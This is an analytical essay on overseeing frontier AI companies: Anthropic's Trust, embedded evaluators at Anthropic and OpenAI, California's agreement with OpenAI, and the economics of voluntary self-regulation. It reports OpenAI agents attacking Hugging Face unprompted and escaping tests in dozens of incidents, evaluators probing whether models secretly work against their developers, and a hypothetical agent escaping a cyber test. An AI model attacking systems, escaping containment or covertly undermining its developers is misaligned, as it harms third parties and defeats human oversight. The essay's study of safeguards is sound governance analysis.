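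Amodei's November outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and controls on the general pace of progress. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

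A company that merely wanted governments to leave it alone would not ask for an agency with the power to block its products. But Amodei also favors a narrow law, which would leave more to internal bodies. Lawfare quotes his advice to intervene "as surgically as possible" and his view that part of the answer must come from voluntary action by companies. And a legislator who learns that Anthropic has a Trust may feel less urgency to regulate, even if its chief executive sincerely recommends regulation.

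Defenders also argue that internal accountability matters most while the law lags behind the technology, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for creating the Trust. Abolishing the Trust during that period would leave an ordinary board, with nobody outside the company to take the trustees' place. They also object to comparing the Trust with a well-drafted statute, because no such statute exists.

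This argument is awkward for Anthropic because it implies that weakening internal checks does the public the most harm during that period. In 2023 the company reasoned that checks and balances become more important as a business matures and affects society more, and it planned for the Trust's power to grow. Instead, the listing gave the founders a say over the board's deciding seat before the law had caught up.

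### Embedded evaluators

The newest version of the idea brings outsiders into the company. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of third-party evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei was alarmed that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of more AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to.

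The proposal was the first step in a plan to slow the whole industry. Companies that agree to slow down need to know that their rivals are doing the same, and evaluators could check this at the level of "nuts and bolts", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Because laws take time, Amodei wanted companies to set standards alongside the regulatory process. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and he called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too. Under the White House Accord later that month, companies made a weaker commitment to work with independent external auditors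 or evaluators.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so examiners work inside it to spot dangerous bets in time. Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority that can punish the bank, whereas an embedded evaluator works at an AI company by invitation and can only report. Evaluators have technical expertise and daily access that most trustees lack, but they have no vote, so they can stop a launch only by persuading someone who has one.

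### What the companies have agreed

Reuters reported, in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, on 16 November. The two best-documented arrangements differ most in whom the evaluators may talk to.

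| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Material | Access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and intermediate versions of selected models, for agreed questions |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
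| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's terms come close to what Amodei promised, but only METR gets them in full. The company plans three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.

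Independence is a harder problem. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy it will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its work, although developers give it free access to their models. But the companies choose all their evaluators, so even an unpaid one has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

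OpenAI divided the work by subject. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

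Several safety researchers said these terms fell far short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, even though employees with something serious to report may be the least willing to let the company know. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused.

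OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord but not the stronger promise Altman made in September.

A separate METR project suggests what inside access can produce. Between mid-August and late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself explained much of the increase. Anthropic's redactions kept METR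 from giving more detailed estimates, but METR published the finding in November, shortly before the company's shares went on sale and while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

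## The case that embedded bodies take the place of regulation

Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, two of the best-known critics of self-governance at AI companies, joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and 2021 respectively, cautiously optimistic that its structure could become a blueprint for responsible development. Their experience on the board led them to conclude, in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024), that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They called on governments to start building effective regulation at once.

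They argued from what they saw as the most favourable case, OpenAI. It began as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AI systems generally smarter than humans would benefit everyone. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital but left the nonprofit in charge, and the board's job was to uphold the mission. If any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, they wrote, it would have been OpenAI, and it failed. On this reasoning, a company with weaker initial commitments should do no better.

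Defenders can answer that better structures now exist. Anthropic's trustees hold no stake in the company, and the attorneys general of two states can enforce the Committee's powers. Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 is also an unclear test of safety oversight, because an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). But Toner and McCauley had good reason to study OpenAI's structure when they joined its board, and the structure still delivered less than they expected. Anyone who judges the newer bodies by their founding documents could be making the same mistake.

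The argument that embedded bodies are weak shows at most that they are not enough. If legislators pass a bill anyway, a weak body has not displaced regulation. Showing displacement requires further evidence, and critics often conflate three claims to support it, any of which could be true while the other two were false: that the bodies lend companies legitimacy, that they give legislators a reason to wait, and that they leave the public with nobody to hold to account.

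### Legitimacy

Anthropic benefits commercially from looking trustworthy. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, an article for Fortune, describes its business as "trust and predictability". Its biggest clients are companies such as banks, insurers and drugmakers. Restraint has also become part of the case for buying its shares. Its preliminary prospectus opens with a letter in which the founders recount holding back their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

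Anthropic may well deserve this reputation, but critics worry that outsiders can see an oversight body's structure and very little of what it does. Gadinis thinks Anthropic leads the industry in writing rules for itself and has explained its decisions clearly, but considers it vulnerable in monitoring its own failures. He points to corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

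Researchers could test the legitimacy claim by telling some people about a company's trust or safety committee, telling others nothing, and comparing how much each group trusted the company. If the two groups trusted it equally, that would count against the claim. Sales material and lobbyists' briefings would be weaker evidence, since they show only what a company hopes people will believe. Even a large effect on trust would leave open whether such committees reduce support for regulation, because people can think well of a company and still want a law.

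### A reason to wait

Legislators have limited time, and they can easily postpone regulating an industry that seems to be policing itself. The American chemical industry is a well-known example. After a toxic leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's trade association found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco and nuclear power firms. It responded with Responsible Care, a set of voluntary commitments on health, safety and the environment that every member had to accept.

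The economist Thomas Lyon writes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, a 2003 article for the magazine Regulation, that the key goals of Responsible Care included forestalling excessive government intervention and winning back the public's trust. When a whole industry regulates itself, he explains, politicians and the public may conclude that it has solved the most urgent problems and that they should spend their effort elsewhere. A past president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

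Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* argues that neither "one self-interested company" nor "a hand-picked corporate consortium" can be trusted to get AI right, because the harms it lists, from lost jobs to AI-assisted suicide, are too broad for any company to settle. It calls for public engagement and government oversight instead. This is a good argument against letting companies have the last word, but it does not establish that legislators are doing so.

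To show that oversight bodies inside AI companies delay regulation, critics would have to separate the bodies' influence from everything else that slows a bill, including party divisions, lobbying over costs, and the dispute between Congress and the states. A late law is weak evidence by itself. A bill that lost a clause because a company pointed to its oversight trust would be stronger evidence. The delay claim would also gain considerable support if legislators acted more slowly on dangers that companies' internal bodies cover than on similar dangers those bodies don't cover. Equal speed on both would weaken the claim somewhat.

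### Nobody to hold to account

Voters can remove a legislator who regulates badly, and courts can overturn an agency's decision. The public has no comparable power over Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

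The public also has no say in whether the Trust survives. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it. Like Mowshowitz, Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, thinks founders and employees could also together overrule the trustees.

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, objects as an investor. In *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, he says that benefit status could in theory help a company balance safety against growth, but that Anthropic's version "keeps full power in the hands of the seven founders" and so prevents public accountability through shareholder activism. His complaint is mainly about the founders' control, which the Trust limits to some degree. Shareholders would also represent the public unreliably,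 since many would want faster releases.

There is also no agreement on what the trustees should achieve. Jill Fisch, who teaches business law at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the meaning of socially responsible AI "just really contestable". Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware requires a benefit corporation to report to shareholders only every other year and does not require it to publish the report. Someone who blamed the trustees for a bad decision would struggle to show which standard they had failed to meet.

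OpenAI's arrangement is less open to this criticism because two attorneys general can enforce it, though they have to find out about a problem first. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. She also said of the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, to its board. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, which should make him less susceptible to the pull of profits.

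The accountability claim is the easiest of the three to check, because most of the evidence is in legal documents, which show who can dismiss an oversight body's members, sue them or demand their records. On those tests, the critics are largely right about Anthropic and partly right about OpenAI. But an ordinary board doesn't answer to the public either, so a company that creates a trust doesn't reduce accountability. The trust displaces regulation only if legislators see it as a reason not to require public accountability by law.

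Selling shares to the public could build support for outside regulation. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) suggests that investors could become a stronger constituency for transparent safety practices, because they stand to lose money if a company cannot control its models. Investors who want proof of safety might support a law requiring independent audits, regardless of the trustees' views.

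### The economics of doing just enough

Economists have studied the delay claim as pre-emptive self-regulation, in which companies voluntarily restrain themselves to remove the demand for a stricter law. (Federal preemption, by which federal law overrides state law, is a separate matter.) Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modeled pre-emptive self-regulation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000).

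The argument starts from the premise that campaigning for a law takes time and money, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. They will do this only if the law would improve on what companies already do voluntarily by enough to justify the effort and expense. A company can therefore avoid the law without matching it, by doing just enough that the remaining gain is not worth a campaign.

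The idea comes from the economics of competition, where an established company may invest heavily to keep a rival from entering its market. In this model, the company instead tries to keep a group of citizens from entering politics. Companies normally deter competitors by worsening their prospects, but this one deters citizens by making them better off, for instance by cutting pollution more than it otherwise would.

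Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since people who already belong to such groups should find it easier to organise. As the theory predicts, companies reduced their toxic releases when the threat grew.

This result supports only half of the displacement argument. It suggests that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but not that their restraint prevents one. Membership in conservation groups is also an imperfect measure of the threat of a law. A region with more members probably has more customers and employees who care about pollution, and they could push a company to clean up even if no legislature were considering a law.

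### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a law on frontier AI would be worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 4. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns, gets the law and ends up with a net gain of 6.

Now suppose companies adopt voluntary measures worth 6.1. The law would add only 3.9, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public keeps the 6.1 and is slightly better off than with the law. The companies are presumably better off too, because they chose measures that cost them less than the law would have.

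The outcome changes if people misjudge the measures. Suppose the measures appear to be worth 6.1 but are really worth 2. People still see a gain of only 3.9 and stay at home, but now they end up with 2 instead of 6.

| Voluntary measures | What people think a law would add | Do they campaign? | What the public ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes | 6 |
| Worth 6.1, and look it | 3.9 | No | 6.1 |
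| Worth 2, but look worth 6.1 | 3.9 | No | 2 |
| Worth 6.1, but look worth 2 | 8 | Yes | 6 |

Displacement does harm when a body seems stronger than it is. A body that is as strong as it seems can keep a law away without leaving the public worse off, which weakens the case of critics who treat any lost law as a loss. The last row is a problem for defenders. If people underrate good voluntary measures and campaign for a law they did not quite need, they lose only 0.1, but if they overrate poor measures, they lose 4. The gap is wide because companies in the model do barely enough to prevent a campaign, so the public has little to lose by being too suspicious. If a company did far more than the minimum, needless suspicion would do more harm.

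The example also suggests that telling people what the bodies' measures are worth could remedy the problem without abolishing the bodies. If people learned that the measures were worth only 2, they would see a gain of 8 from the law and would campaign for it. By that reasoning, Anthropic made harmful displacement less likely when it published the Trust's agreement in October 2026, even though readers found the Trust weaker than its reputation. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's Committee makes harmful displacement more likely by refusing to disclose whether it has ever delayed a release, because people have to guess what the Committee is worth.

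### One company or a whole industry

In the model, the whole industry makes a single decision, but Anthropic's Trust covers only one developer. Suppose six companies pose equal risks and restraint by all six would be worth 6.1. Restraint by one is then worth about 1, so the law would still add about 9 and people would campaign for it. A body at a single company should therefore do little to prevent a law unless legislators assume that its competitors are just as careful. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on environmental rules that are consistent with this, with the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined a voluntary programme.

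A company that acts alone may even make a law stricter. Lyon gives the example of DuPont, the leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve production by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999, and in 1990 governments tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont had shown that substitutes were feasible. It also had a large lead in producing them, so the stricter rule hurt its competitors more than it hurt DuPont.

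Anthropic's support for compulsory embedded evaluators resembles DuPont's strategy more than Responsible Care. The company already has evaluators in place, and a law would make its rivals bear the same cost. This gives it a selfish reason to want some regulation, which makes its public support easier to believe. But it also has a reason to prefer rules that fit what it already does, and those may not be the rules the public most needs.

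Lyon worries more about voluntary programmes sponsored by governments. He says American officials tend to create them when political resistance rules out anything stronger. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, abandoned it by June after fierce opposition, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. Companies have more reason to spend money on defeating a bill if they expect a mild programme to replace it. The parallel with the White House Accord is loose, because Lyon was writing about programmes that gave companies free technical help and other modest subsidies. But the Accord too offers favourable publicity in return for promises that are not legally binding.

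### Uncertain campaigns, hidden weaknesses and disasters

The worked example assumes that a campaign for the law always succeeds, but real campaigns often fail. If this one has an even chance of success, voluntary measures worth 2.1 are enough to prevent it. The law would add 7.9, so the campaign would gain the public 3.95 on average, just under its cost of 4. The public is still no worse off than if companies had done nothing, because the campaign would then have been worth only 1 on average after costs. But companies can influence those odds. If their lobbying turns a certain success into an even chance, they can prevent the campaign by offering the public 2.1 instead of 6.1.

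The example also assumes that people know what the law and the voluntary measures are worth. That is a reasonable simplification for a chemical plant, whose releases can be measured every year, but a poor one for an oversight body. If a trust never objects, the company may be careful or the trust may have given up, and outsiders could not tell which. The value of the law is also hard to estimate when experts disagree about how dangerous the next model will be. Companies hold much of the evidence on both questions, so any errors are likely to favour them.

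Lyon argued in 2003 that the public is unlikely to be harmed even so. If voluntary action proves inadequate, citizens can use the political resources they saved to campaign later, perhaps for stronger rules that build on what companies have already done. This argument is sound where failures are visible and people can repair the damage, which may be true of much of the harm from AI, including some of the harms that Persuasion lists. It is a poor answer to the catastrophic risks for which Anthropic created its Trust.

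Suppose the law's value of 10 has two parts. Preventing everyday harms is worth 4, and preventing a disaster that has a one in a hundred chance of happening and would do 600 worth of harm is worth 6 on average. A company's oversight body prevents the everyday harms just as well as the law would, but it gives way in the one case that leads to disaster, because that is when the most money is at stake, so it is worth only 4. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred its record will look perfect, and people may reasonably conclude that a law would add nothing. If they don't campaign for one, they get 4 instead of a net 6. That loss is modest on average, but it comes from a small chance of an enormous one. They could still campaign after the disaster, but the law would come too late to prevent it.

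## The case for bodies that the law requires and supervises

Some scholars of regulation argue that a company's internal monitors work when a public authority backs them, so there is no need to choose between the company's oversight and a regulator's. In their view, the law should require the monitor, and a regulator should approve the rules it applies and punish the company for ignoring it. Such a monitor can hardly displace the law that requires it, though legislators might still be slower to pass further laws.

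### How enforced self-regulation works

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, gave the best-known account of this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They called it enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes and polices its own rules, and a public authority approves them and punishes breaches. They wanted an alternative to voluntary codes, which companies can ignore, and to detailed government rules, which fit no company exactly and soon go out of date.

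Suppose a developer tests how well its models can break into computers. A statute requires the company to write a rule for containing those tests but doesn't specify the content. The company's first draft lets the engineers decide whether to stop a test if an agent (a model carrying out a task on its own) reaches the internet. The agency invites public comment and rejects the draft, because engineers with a deadline have a reason to continue. The second draft requires them to stop at once and to restart only if the head of compliance agrees. The agency approves this version, so breaking the company's rule is now illegal.

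Months later an AI agent escapes during a test. The head of compliance orders a halt, but a senior manager overrules her. In an ordinary company she could complain or resign. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme she must report the decision to the agency, and she commits an offence if she doesn't. The agency can then investigate and seek a penalty. Its inspectors also check her team's work from time to time, because problems may go unreported.

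Suppose an internal overseer must tell a public authority when a manager overrules her. She does not have to win the argument inside the company, because a manager who knows about this duty has a good reason not to overrule her. The same duty would help trustees who lose a board vote over a launch, because the authority would hear about the vote while it could still act.

### Evidence from chemical plants and air pollution

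In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied what happens without that authority. They examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 American plants owned by some 1,500 companies. They weighted each plant's reported toxic releases by how harmful the chemicals were, then compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

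Members faced no explicit penalty for ignoring the programme's codes, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without one. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that from 1988 to 2001, plants owned by members increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants owned by other companies.

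These findings apply only partly to AI developers. A careless chemical company could hide among many members and benefit from their reputation, which is much harder in an industry with a handful of famous companies. But the researchers could detect the failure only because federal law made plants report their releases every year. There is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI developer's conduct is, and six companies are too few for this kind of statistical comparison. Responsible Care was also an industry-wide programme, so it is closer to the White House Accord than to a trust inside one company.

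In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies keep their promises to police themselves. They used records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them. Short and Toffel treated accepting this offer as a promise to self-regulate and checked whether compliance then improved.

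Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

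The first two results are compatible, because a company can expect regular inspections without anyone having threatened it over a particular promise. A company that promises under threat may mainly want to end the threat. OpenAI made its 2025 commitments while two attorneys general were deciding whether to object to its restructuring, so on this evidence the attorneys general should watch the company closely. Anthropic set up its Trust without such pressure, which is a better sign, but no public inspector checks the Trust's work.

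Regulators did not choose at random which plants to inspect, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of inspection from other differences between plants. The Clean Air Act also had inspectors, settled standards and decades of practice. Frontier AI regulation has little of this yet, so a new statute may not have the same effect immediately.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI's Committee is the closest existing case of a state-backed oversight body at a frontier developer. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, with prompting the company to change course. If that is right, public officials preserved an internal check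 that the company had been prepared to give up.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could demand changes at OpenAI because it began as a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and California's supervises charitable assets. Anthropic was never a charity, so neither state could use the same powers to demand changes to the Trust.

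The Committee's power to halt a release is one of 20 commitments OpenAI made in an agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), signed on 27 October 2025. The agreement also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give the nonprofit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties to each. The company must report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year.

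Senior company managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The nonprofit must also give the office at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a material reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights, including its sole right to appoint the company's directors;
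- a move of either headquarters out of California.

OpenAI must give notice before materially changing the Committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. Bonta may hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Notice gives the state time to object or go to court, but not a veto.

The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the agreement, and the agreement sets no fine for a breach. Only the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit are parties to it, so an employee or advocacy group that saw a breach would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act.

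OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone, because both parties must consent in writing. This protects the Committee better than an ordinary board resolution, which the same board could later reverse. But a future attorney general could agree to weaker terms without a vote of the legislature, and the agreement does not require a public hearing first. Some commitments also last only as long as the nonprofit holds its special shares. The nonprofit's board may give those up, although the company's other shareholders cannot make that decision for it.

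In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to renegotiate the deal in the opposite direction because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) had called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

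### How the agreement has worked

Kolter had declined to say whether the Committee had ever delayed a release. In May 2026, he testified under oath in Musk's case that it had formally requested delays twice and that its requests for more information had caused others. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported this testimony in a September review of the 20 commitments and noted that the public still did not know when or why the delays happened. Kolter's disclosure came through a private lawsuit, and California's agreement did not require OpenAI to publish this information.

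The reviewers confirmed that OpenAI had kept five of the 20 commitments. They could only presume that it had kept another eight, because the evidence was private, and they marked three as possible breaches. The contract behind the Committee's approval right was among the missing documents, so outsiders could not tell which decisions counted as "safety and security". The reviewers also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the time of the review, OpenAI had not appointed a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, but it appears to have done so when Christiano joined in September.

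A larger test came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had also issued a subpoena.

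California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation two weeks later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that agents had escaped from tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

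OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The states have therefore acted against OpenAI mainly with public powers they already had. California's two claims rest on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to other businesses, and neither is a claim for breach of the 2025 agreement. A state does not need such an agreement to investigate a developer. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general were examining OpenAI's record on user safety, data practices and child protection in June.

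The agreement may still have helped Bonta's office learn which questions to ask through regular meetings, but neither side has said what they discussed. The complaint suggests that any help was limited, since it accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The agreement entitles the state to timely information about OpenAI's operations before those meetings, but it does not require the Committee to report an incident or to say when management has rejected its advice, and both duties are central to Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme.

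### What the statutes require

SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks, comes closer to that scheme in one respect, because developers must also follow what they publish. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the law does not require a trust or board committee, and no agency approves the text beforehand.

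SB 53 could still make existing bodies better informed. It requires large developers to give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share those reports with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. Kolter is entitled to see the safety information that OpenAI's company directors receive, so a warning that management left out of its briefings could reach the Committee through him.

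Two other California bills dealt with outside review of AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers that volunteered, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The original version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. Neither version required developers to set up an internal body or hire an auditor. California's auditor independence rules of September 2026 help determine whose audits deserve trust, which matters more once another law makes audits compulsory.

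Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, so a board committee at a covered company will be able to compare management's account with the auditor's. New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on disclosure, but it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. That office could become the kind of agency needed for enforced self-regulation.

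The European Union comes closest to requiring an internal body. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not require a board committee, but the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, says companies should assign oversight of these risks to a committee of the board or to a suitable independent body. The code also says companies should assign someone to check that their risk procedures work and should generally use independent outside evaluators.

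The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Signatories send their safety frameworks to the Office. They can launch without its approval, but the Office can demand changes later.

| Measure | What it requires of governance | Public authority's role |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of internal practices, plus a staff reporting channel; no set internal body or auditor | Attorney general can seek penalties |
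| California SB 813, as introduced | None of the three; outside certification is voluntary | Attorney general approves the certifiers |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | None of the three; rules for auditors | State agency keeps a register |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | State office assesses developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor every year from 2028 | State law makes the audit compulsory |
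| EU AI Act | Risk management and reporting to the authorities; no set internal body | AI Office can order changes and fine |
| EU code of practice | Internal oversight body and, in general, outside evaluators, for companies that sign | AI Office receives frameworks and checks compliance |

If Anthropic abolished its Trust, it could still comply with SB 53 by accurately describing whatever replaced it. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general would make it harder for the company to drop the Committee. In Europe, either company could replace its body with another suitable one, but a signatory with none would have to explain itself to a regulator.

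### Box-ticking

The most troubling evidence that companies will treat such duties as paperwork comes from OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally and commits the company to working with outside evaluators. The new framework mostly covers models released to others and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

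If a law punishes a company for breaking its own promises, a sensible lawyer would advise the company to promise less. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to write rules that suited themselves, so they wanted an agency to be able to reject a draft. SB 53 gives developers this reason to promise less because it makes their promises enforceable without giving an agency that power.

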